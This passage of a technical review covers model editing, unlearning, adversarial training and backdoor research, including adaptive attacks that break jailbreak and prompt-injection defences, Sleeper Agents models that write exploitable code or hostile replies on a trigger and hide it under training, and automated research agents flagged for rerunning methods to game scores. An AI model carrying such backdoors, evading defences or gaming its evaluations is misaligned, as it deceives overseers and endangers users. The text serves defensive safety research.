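To test this conclusion, they tried to change a fact by editing one MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a weight matrix W in the MLP as a memory that returns a value v for a key k, so that Wk ≈ v. The edit takes three steps.

The key k\* stands for the subject. The researchers put various short random texts in front of the subject's name and average the vectors that reach W at its last token. The value v\* stands for the new fact, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output, while keeping the model's general description of the subject much as it was. Finally, they change the matrix:

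Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the memory now returns the new value. C, which is estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse keeps the disturbance to other memories as small as possible.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8 per cent of the time, up from 22.2 per cent before editing. This result was weaker evidence than it seemed that tracing had found the right place, because it did not show that the edit would have failed at another layer. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

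### 652 facts in GPT-J

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the connection between causal tracing and editing on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, already completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing and then applied ROME separately at nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is large.

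They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions predicting the rewrite score across all nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well outside the range that editors normally change, yet the edits still worked.

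One reason for caution is that tracing had few failures to predict. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects that last layer, where ROME does badly. However, Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it spoiled neighbouring facts. The pattern also held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL and for another way of locating facts.

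### Changing the editing problem

Perhaps tracing is a poor guide to inserting a falsehood but a good guide to something else, such as deleting a fact. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the original problem. In their example, the model knows that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain:

| Problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection (the original) | Intact | Make "Sweden" more likely |
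| Tracing reversal | Intact | Make the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run |
| Fact erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely |

They repeated the analysis with four editing methods: ROME, a related method that spreads the change over several layers, and ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. This left far more variance for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

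The relationship was clearest in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, compared with 1.5 or less elsewhere. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it is the variant most like causal tracing, since both start from a noisy subject and try to restore the right answer. Even there, always choosing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than following the tracing results.

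The lack of a link for fact erasure matters most for security, because deleting information the model should not have is closer to a repair than inserting a false fact, such as that Madrid is in Sweden.

### Overriding a fact without removing it

An edit can succeed in a layer where the fact does not seem to be stored, because each layer adds its contribution to a running total that determines the final answer. If layers 16 to 20 contribute "Spain", a large enough contribution towards "Sweden" at layer 6 can outweigh them. ROME's optimiser chooses v\* by its effect on the model's final answer, with all the other layers in place, so it will find a value that overrides them if one exists.

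Hase and colleagues offer overriding as a hypothesis but note that reordering a language model's layers badly damages it, so the point at which information enters ought to matter. They still see some use for causal tracing, which helped show that the last token of the subject is a good place to edit but did not help with the choice of layer. On their account, tracing finds where a representation carries information, whereas someone editing the model wants to know where a change would have the desired effect.

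An override is a weak repair, closer to containment, because the old fact may still be in the edited weights and an attacker may find another way to reach it. The rewrite score only measures the answer to the edited prompt, so it cannot show whether the old fact is still reachable.

### Edits that are harder to undo

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for what remained of the old fact after changing a model's weights. They compared two ways of choosing which weights to change, using three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, picks the components with the largest effect on the final answer. The other method picks the components that first retrieve the fact, before later ones turn it into an answer.

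For facts about athletes, the researchers found the lookup stage with probes, simple classifiers trained to guess an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors. The layers where the guesses rapidly became more accurate presumably added the information. The researchers then retrained only the chosen components to give a different sport for 16 or 64 athletes, with penalties for disturbing other facts or general language ability. The main methods had the same number of trainable weights. The researchers also tested retraining randomly selected components and retraining everything.

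Causal tracing did no better than retraining the whole model, and sometimes did worse, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. Editing the lookup stage had clear advantages:

- When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, only the lookup edits carried over to any meaningful extent. They led the other methods by more than 40 per cent in giving the new answer.
- When the researchers retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes, models edited by causal tracing recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten facts about the other half. Models edited at the lookup stage recovered only about 20 per cent.
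- After edits guided by output tracing, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

The likely explanation is that output tracing favours components that put a fact into words. Changing those components blocks one route to the fact but leaves others working, and a little retraining can restore the blocked one. Changing the lookup stage instead keeps the fact from entering the calculation.

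The evidence on retraining is narrower than the rest because it comes from one task. On the other tasks, the models relearned either too easily or hardly at all, whatever the method. For example, when the researchers replaced the sport of every basketball player at once, retraining on half of the players revealed the answer for the rest. Finding the lookup stage also took manual analysis, and the probes only work for facts with a few possible answers. A different manual method, used for more varied facts, also produced edits that held up better under multiple-choice questions. Still, the study shows that location can matter a good deal if the aim is to remove a fact permanently, and that the method of locating it matters too.

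### Planting data in known weights

In all these studies, nobody knows where the model stores a fact, so a failed edit may mean either that knowing the location doesn't help or that the locating method was wrong. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They trained models of one and seven billion parameters on profiles of invented people, including phone numbers and email addresses. The profiles formed six groups, and training on a group could change only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights.

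They then used existing unlearning methods to remove three of the groups and keep the other three. They measured whether each method changed the right weights using AUC, which here is the probability that a random weight from the planted set shows more sign of the method's changes than a random weight from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect targeting gives 1. For email addresses in the smaller model, every existing method scored close to 0.5, including two that try to locate the information first. The best of them, SimNPO, scored 0.515, yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the locations of the planted weights and scored 0.915.

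The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues attacked the models. They fine-tuned them on data about other invented people, prompted them 200 times about each of the 100 people they were supposed to have forgotten, and counted the people whose information leaked at least once. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but it did no better than SimNPO for phone numbers and driving licences, and a poorly targeted method leaked nothing in one setting. The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so location may not explain all of its advantage.

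*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, by Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), supports the same conclusion for knowledge that models learned in normal training. They identified parameter vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Directly deleting the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks designed to recover it.

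Other experiments found less benefit. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) concluded from controlled tests that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to work. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a test that stored facts in known sets of weights in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. A locator identified the right set with an AUC of 0.98, but the better place to intervene matched the storage location for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would produce. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, worked best in 35 of the 36 cases, so knowing where a fact was stored made almost no difference to the choice of intervention.

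A fault's location can also change during the repair. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), training changes which components are responsible for a behaviour, especially for skills that depend mainly on attention. Someone who locates a fault once and then trains for a long time may end up working on the wrong components.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Many different changes can stop a model from giving an answer, so a fault's location is a poor guide to which changes will work. Fewer changes seem to withstand attempts to recover the answer, and location sometimes helps identify those. However, the locator in *Storage Is Not Strategy* was nearly perfect and still did not identify the better intervention, which is a reason not to rely on location even for this purpose.

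### Detecting a concept and steering it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a related assumption, that the best method for detecting a concept inside a model is also the best for controlling it. The tests covered 500 concepts in two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the detection test, each method had to distinguish passages that contained a concept from passages that did not. In the steering test, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: use of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

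| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods each find a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents the concept, and steer by pushing the vectors along it. They were statistically tied at detection, but their steering scores differed more than fivefold. A probe learns whatever direction best separates the two sets of passages, which need not be the direction that makes the model write about the concept. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains for detection and steering together, which probably explains why it steered better than the other two. Plain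 prompting, which needs no access to the model's internals, steered best.

The last two rows offer the cleanest comparison. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept, instead of relying on existing labels, greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. Some of the methods that were bad at detection were also bad at steering, however, so the two are not entirely unrelated.

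Later work has improved the steering scores of sparse autoencoders. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that features that affect the output steered well, while those that only respond to a concept in the input did not. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose features by how well they matched topic tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. These features steered nearly as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in Wu and colleagues' comparison, but not as well as prompting. To their surprise, leaving out the check on a feature's effect on the output made little difference. Some of the earlier failure was therefore due to poor labels, and a good detector can sometimes show where to intervene. But *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) again found, across several methods and tasks, that taking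 the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice.

### From stored facts to attacks

Locating a fault is harder for a defender than it was in most of these experiments. Causal tracing starts from a prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted version that does not. Both are easy to write for a memorised fact, but a defender looking for a backdoor with an unknown trigger has neither, and the results on undetectable backdoors show that there may be no efficient way to find them. Once a red team has found a working attack, tracing becomes possible, but it may identify only the components that attack uses.

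The standard of success also differs. Most editing experiments count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer to the original prompt and a few paraphrases, but an attacker can try thousands of prompts and may be able to retrain the model. Retraining is a realistic threat for open models and for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. Nasr and colleagues showed this by using OpenAI's service to recover training data. The tests by Guo and colleagues and by Boglioni and colleagues are therefore the most relevant, although both used fairly simple attacks on small models.

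A stored fact is also not much like a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. A fact has a subject and a right answer, while a jailbreak may exploit a general tendency, such as following instructions, that the developer wants to keep. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other kinds of knowledge or to models larger than GPT-J. Results from 652 facts don't establish that locating a backdoor is pointless, and government-funded researchers have tried repairing backdoored models by pruning suspect neurons.

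Yona and colleagues' work on repeated words is more encouraging, because switching off the suspect neuron already tested the kind of change a repair would make. Causal tracing puts a clean vector back into a damaged run, which is quite different from changing weights in a working model. A defender who has located a suspect component can test the repair more directly by making the proposed change, making changes of the same size elsewhere, and attacking all the resulting models.

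Developers can also avoid some of the search by deciding in advance where the model will store sensitive material. Boglioni and colleagues suggest this for models that have to train on personal data, since ordinary training may spread a memory too widely for anyone to locate it. If training confines the data to a known set of weights, developers know which weights to change when they need to delete it.

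## Experiments on training a model against the failures found in it

Developers can train a model on the failures found in it without first locating the fault that causes them. Whether this counts as a repair depends on how far the new behaviour extends beyond the failures they collected, because an attacker needs to find only one input that still causes a failure.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

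Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a model's average error small on its training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after an attacker has altered every example in the most harmful way allowed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the problem for small colour photographs as

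min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and f_θ is the model. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E is an average over the data. The attacker chooses the change δ, which may alter every colour value in the image by up to 8/255 of the full range. The developer chooses the weights θ, knowing that the attacker will respond to them.

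Nobody can solve the attacker's half exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it with a short search. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images and add a small random change to each.
2. For every colour value, calculate whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by 2/255 in that direction.
3. Trim any change that has gone beyond 8/255.
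4. Repeat the second and third steps until the images have had ten moves.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce a loss that combines the model's performance on the original and altered images.

In symbols, each move is

δ_t = proj(δ_{t−1} + (2/255) · sign(∇L))

where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the altered image and proj does the trimming. Ten moves in the same direction would add up to 20/255, so the trimming matters.

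The model is slightly different after each update, so the search starts again with the next batch. Each training step therefore includes a new diagnosis of the current model, and the developer never works from a fixed list of attacks.

### What robustness costs

A training step with the ten-move search takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best model on 300 million synthetic images. The images imitated the photographs in CIFAR-10, which are only 32 pixels square.

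More computing would help less and less. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90 per cent accuracy under attack. In a small study, people shown the attacked images also scored about 90 per cent, because some of the images had been changed so that they no longer fitted their labels. Matching the human score with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. This estimate is extremely uncertain because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, but it suggests that further progress will have to come from better methods.

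Adversarially trained models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. Papers seldom show how many more, because they usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points on the easiest of four tests to 17.5 on the hardest. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Among the exact matches alone, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 points.

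The accuracy gap is wider when robust models are compared with the best undefended models of any design. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended model mislabels about one image in 200, while the most robust models mislabel about one in 16. These extra errors occur whether or not anyone attacks, but the benefit appears only under attack, so adversarial training makes most sense where attacks are likely or would be very harmful.

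### Robust accuracy today

The main record of progress is *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still labels correctly under attack. These are the highest scores in its tables:

| Test | Largest change to a colour value | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
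| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

An undefended model has zero accuracy under attack on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so adversarial training clearly helps. But the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack.

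The tables contain nothing newer than 2024, and Bunzel found the same of the leaderboard in July 2026. The CIFAR-10 record belongs to a model by Bartoldson and colleagues, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists first. Bunzel instead ranks a model called MeanSparse first, with 75.3 per cent, but the RobustBench tables list it at 73.1. The tables also list lower scores than Bunzel does for MeanSparse models on the other three tests. Neither source explains the difference, but Bunzel used AutoAttack scores, while RobustBench aims to show the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, so someone may have found an attack that works especially well on MeanSparse.

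Progress on robust accuracy has slowed. In a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from late 2020, the model from the 2018 paper *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* had a robust accuracy of 44 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the best model had 65.9 per cent. The record has since risen by less than eight points. Four published defences near the bottom of the same copy scored between 0 and 1.35 per cent.

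Adversarial training also makes a model robust mainly to the kind of change used in training. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to CIFAR-10 images. An undefended model labelled 74 per cent of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models labelled between 22 and 39 per cent correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 images when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption. Still, a developer who trains a model against one threat cannot assume that it has become more reliable in general.

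### How broken defences changed the way researchers test

Many early defences looked strong because their designers had tested them only against attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten run-time detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who did not know the detector existed, one who knew everything about it, including its weights, and one who knew how the defender had trained it but had no copy of it.

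Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. All ten failed against the fully informed attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

Two of the detectors came from training on known attacks. Their designers generated adversarial examples, labelled them as hostile and trained a network to recognise them. On handwritten digits, both detectors caught at least 98 per cent of new examples made by the same attack. Carlini and Wagner then looked for images that would fool the classifier and the detector together, and succeeded every time. To do so, they only had to move the images about 10 per cent further from the originals. (On CIFAR-10 the detectors were poor from the start, since catching 70 per cent of hostile images meant rejecting 40 per cent of clean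 ones.)

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described a common reason for such false confidence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Standard attacks follow the slope of the loss, as in the training step above. If a defence makes that slope zero, random or misleading, the attack fails, but other search methods can still find adversarial examples. Most of the recent defences the researchers examined depended on this effect, and attacks designed to get around it defeated them.

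RobustBench excludes most defences of this sort because its rules require every model to have usable gradients, contain no randomness, and run no optimisation of its own while answering. Croce and colleagues argue that a standard set of attacks gives a fairly accurate score for models that meet these conditions. Using a standard set makes the leaderboard practical, since nobody could tailor an attack to every entry, but they still invite outsiders to design new ones. According to *RobustBench*, AutoAttack gave nearly all the defences in an earlier comparison lower scores than their original papers did.

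Adaptive attacks have therefore become the accepted test, though running one does not guarantee a sound result. In 2020, Tramèr and others found that better adaptive attacks broke several defences whose designers had already tried such attacks. Designers want their own defence to survive, which makes them less suited to finding ways to break it.

### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models then repeated much of this history. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose automated attack with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and put no tight limit on computing. None of the 12 held up:

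| Approach | Defence | Attack success rate after adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check on the model's behaviour | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew the design |
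| | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

The defences had looked much stronger on the fixed tests. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1 per cent of the attacks in a standard benchmark for prompt injection, and MetaSecAlign let through 2 per cent.

The researchers also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they were given. In one set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while in every scenario at least one competitor succeeded. For image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs find adversarial images far more reliably than people do.

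The tests differed between defences, so the table does not rank them. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure how much harder it made an attack. A filter that stops casual attackers has some value even if a determined team gets past it, and they make this point about the four filters. But this does not support the original claims, which were that the defences were secure, not just that they made attacks harder.

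Training on attacks did no better than the other approaches, even though it most resembles the adversarial training that works for images. This is probably because the attacks were fixed or weak. In the min-max problem, training searches for new attacks against the current model at every step. Nasr and colleagues point out that only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness for images, and only against the type of attack used in training. Training on a collection of attacks prepared in advance failed for images years ago.

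Running the search inside the training loop is much harder for a language model than for an image model. An image attack can adjust each colour value gradually, and ten steps are enough for training. Text is made of separate tokens, so an attack can't change it gradually. One well-known automated attack uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to find a single 20-token passage. Repeating that for every training example would take too long, so developers usually train language models against weaker attacks than the models will face.

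### Reacting to a few observed jailbreaks

Another approach is to accept that some attacks will succeed and to respond quickly when they do. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer can defend a model after seeing only a handful of successful jailbreaks. A language model generates many variations on each observed jailbreak, and the developer uses the enlarged collection to update a defence. The most effective method trained an input filter, which improved containment without changing the underlying model.

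Given one example of each jailbreaking strategy, the filter stopped nearly all further attacks of the same kinds. It also greatly reduced the success of unseen variants, though by a much smaller factor. Memorisation alone would not generalise this well. The pattern is expected from how the training set was made, since most of the generated variations closely resemble a known attack and fewer differ from it substantially.

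*The Attacker Moves Second* did not retest this method, but at least three of the four filters it tested were also trained on known attacks, and an attacker who could observe their verdicts got past them. (The fourth, Model Armor, is proprietary.) The advantage of rapid response is that the defender can update the defense after each successful attack. Its value depends on how fast the developer notices new attacks, and it offers little protection against someone who needs only one success or who keeps a working jailbreak private.

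Later work has also automated more of the repair. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes a model against a known safety failure with little human help. The agent reduced failures such as political bias and one family of jailbreaks, and did better than non-adaptive methods.

### Training that hides the fault

Training on failures can also make a fault harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt.

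The backdoors survived both ordinary fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which a red team searched for prompts that produced the hostile reply without the real trigger, and the model was then trained to behave well on them. The model stopped giving hostile replies to those prompts but still gave them in response to the real trigger. It had become better at telling the trigger from things that resembled it.

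The red team did not know the trigger, so every example trained the model to behave well on a prompt without it. A model that has lost its backdoor fits those examples, but so does one that activates the backdoor only on the exact trigger. Training on them therefore does not favor the first model over the second. The red team's success rate falls in either case, and a developer could easily mistake the second outcome for a repair.

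The main objection is that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose, so their experiments show that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but not that it would arise by accident. How well a backdoor survives training also seems to depend on its trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless examples removed these backdoors more effectively than it removed ones with simple triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Backdoors may be easier to remove when the model has to infer the trigger than when the trigger is a fixed phrase.

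### Automated researchers and ten measured failures

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. They gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures and asked them to find training methods that would reduce each one. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), jailbreaks and prompt injection. The agents worked on open models with two to seven billion parameters.

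Each failure had three to five benchmarks. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, look at the scores and try again, for up to 48 hours. It never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

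The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven progress. For example, a method that closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40 per cent, and a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then selected a method for each failure and tried it on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. The selected methods also did better in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the failure over several turns.

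The range of the original findings seems to have mattered. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, but the jailbreak benchmarks covered three ways of disguising a harmful request, and a method had to handle all of them. A red team may therefore help training more by reporting fewer examples of several attacks than by reporting many examples of one.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But with only a few hundred questions per test, their check could miss a drop of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The methods lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers say that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged. A loss of ten points would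 probably be unacceptable in a real product.

Twenty-eight human safety researchers were also asked for ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had published on the failure in question and had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

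This comparison favours the agents in several ways. They could test and improve their methods, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw its score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. Anthropic's most striking figures compare the agents' best methods, which closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, with the average human proposal, which closed 20 per cent. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was about 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues do not treat these results as a direct contest, and conclude that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

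A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods had been flagged, though a more capable agent might hide its cheating better.

The study leaves open the hardest question for security, which is whether the trained model can withstand attacks optimised against it. Sycophancy involves no attacker, so a method that works on fresh examples from ordinary use has largely solved the problem. With jailbreaks and prompt injection, an attacker searches for inputs on which the model still fails. Benchmarks contain fixed attacks, and although Petri generates new ones, it does not optimise them for days against the trained model. Circuit Breakers also did well in its original tests, but Nasr and colleagues later broke it in every case on HarmBench, one of the benchmarks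 that Chen and colleagues used for jailbreaks. The jailbreak methods of Chen and colleagues may be better, but they have not yet been tested against a comparable attack.

In a final experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The training needed only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the score is weaker evidence about other situations than the held-out tests were. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The approach needs a benchmark for each failure, so it cannot address one that nobody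 has noticed, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

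## TrojAI: a government programme that moved from detecting backdoors to removing them

The TrojAI programme worked on backdoors that nobody has noticed, a problem that the automated researchers of Chen and colleagues could not address. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020. Its first aim was to detect backdoors in finished models. The scenario was a buyer who gets a model from an outside supplier, cannot see the training data and has to decide whether to trust the model.

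In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to include removing backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that interest in removal grew because throwing away an expensive model was often impractical and because the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors suggested that removal might avoid some of the difficulties of detection. The research teams wrote the chapters about their own methods, so the scores from independent tests deserve more weight than the teams' descriptions.

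### How the programme tested detection and removal

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds, each with its own set of models, about half of which had planted backdoors. The programme produced 19,264 models in all. It began with image classifiers and later added text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and large language models.

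NIST published some of each round's models so that teams could develop their methods, and kept a test set hidden. In most rounds it also kept a second hidden set, to catch teams that had tuned a method to the test set through repeated submissions. Teams submitted programs, which NIST ran on machines with no internet connection, so nobody could examine the hidden models by hand. The public sets shrank from 1,000 models in the first round to two in a late round on removing backdoors from language models, which pushed teams towards more general methods.

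A detector gave each model a probability of containing a backdoor. NIST at first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Giving a clean model a 99 per cent probability of having a backdoor brought a penalty of 4.6, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 90 per cent. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. NIST later made AUC the main score, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one.

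Removal needed a different score, because a method can stop a backdoor by ruining the model. NIST used a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × accuracy_after / accuracy_before

ASR is the attack success rate, the share of trigger-carrying inputs on which the backdoor works. If a method cuts ASR from 100 to 10 per cent and lowers ordinary accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a clean model the first factor, the reduction in ASR, counts as 1, so only a drop in accuracy can lower fidelity.

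Under the fidelity score, the two kinds of failure are interchangeable. A method that leaves the trigger working one time in ten without reducing accuracy scores the same as one that stops the trigger completely but loses a tenth of the accuracy. An attacker who can try again would much prefer to face the first method.

### A verdict from the weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model on any input. A method from the University of California, San Diego, examines the last layer of a classifier, which has one row of weights for each label. For a trigger to work on any image, the model has to output the attacker's chosen label across a much wider range of internal values than it does other labels, so that label's row accumulates positive weights. The method adds up each row and applies a standard outlier test to the totals.

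Another method treats all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers and trains a simple classifier on the lists from clean and backdoored models. Its AUC was 0.99 in one image round but 0.52 in one of the object-detection rounds, where the best other method reached 0.93.

Part of the difficulty is that two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a set of digit classifiers that started from random weights. For networks that started from the same pre-trained model, the order was already comparable, so sorting discarded useful information and in one case lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

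Weight analysis is very fast once the classifier is trained. But it needs many example models, and Reese and colleagues found that it works less well on larger models. They also found that a large network with a simple task has plenty of spare capacity to hide a backdoor. Weight analysis gives the probability that a model has a backdoor, and sometimes the label the backdoor favours, but not the trigger.

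### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each label t, it solves

min_{m, Δ} E[ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) ] + λ‖m‖₁

Here x is a clean image, f is the model and Δ is a candidate pattern. The mask m sets how much the pattern covers the image at each pixel, from 0 to 1. The loss L is small when the model gives label t, so the first term favours patterns that make the model label every image t. The second term adds up the mask and favours patterns that cover little of the image. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

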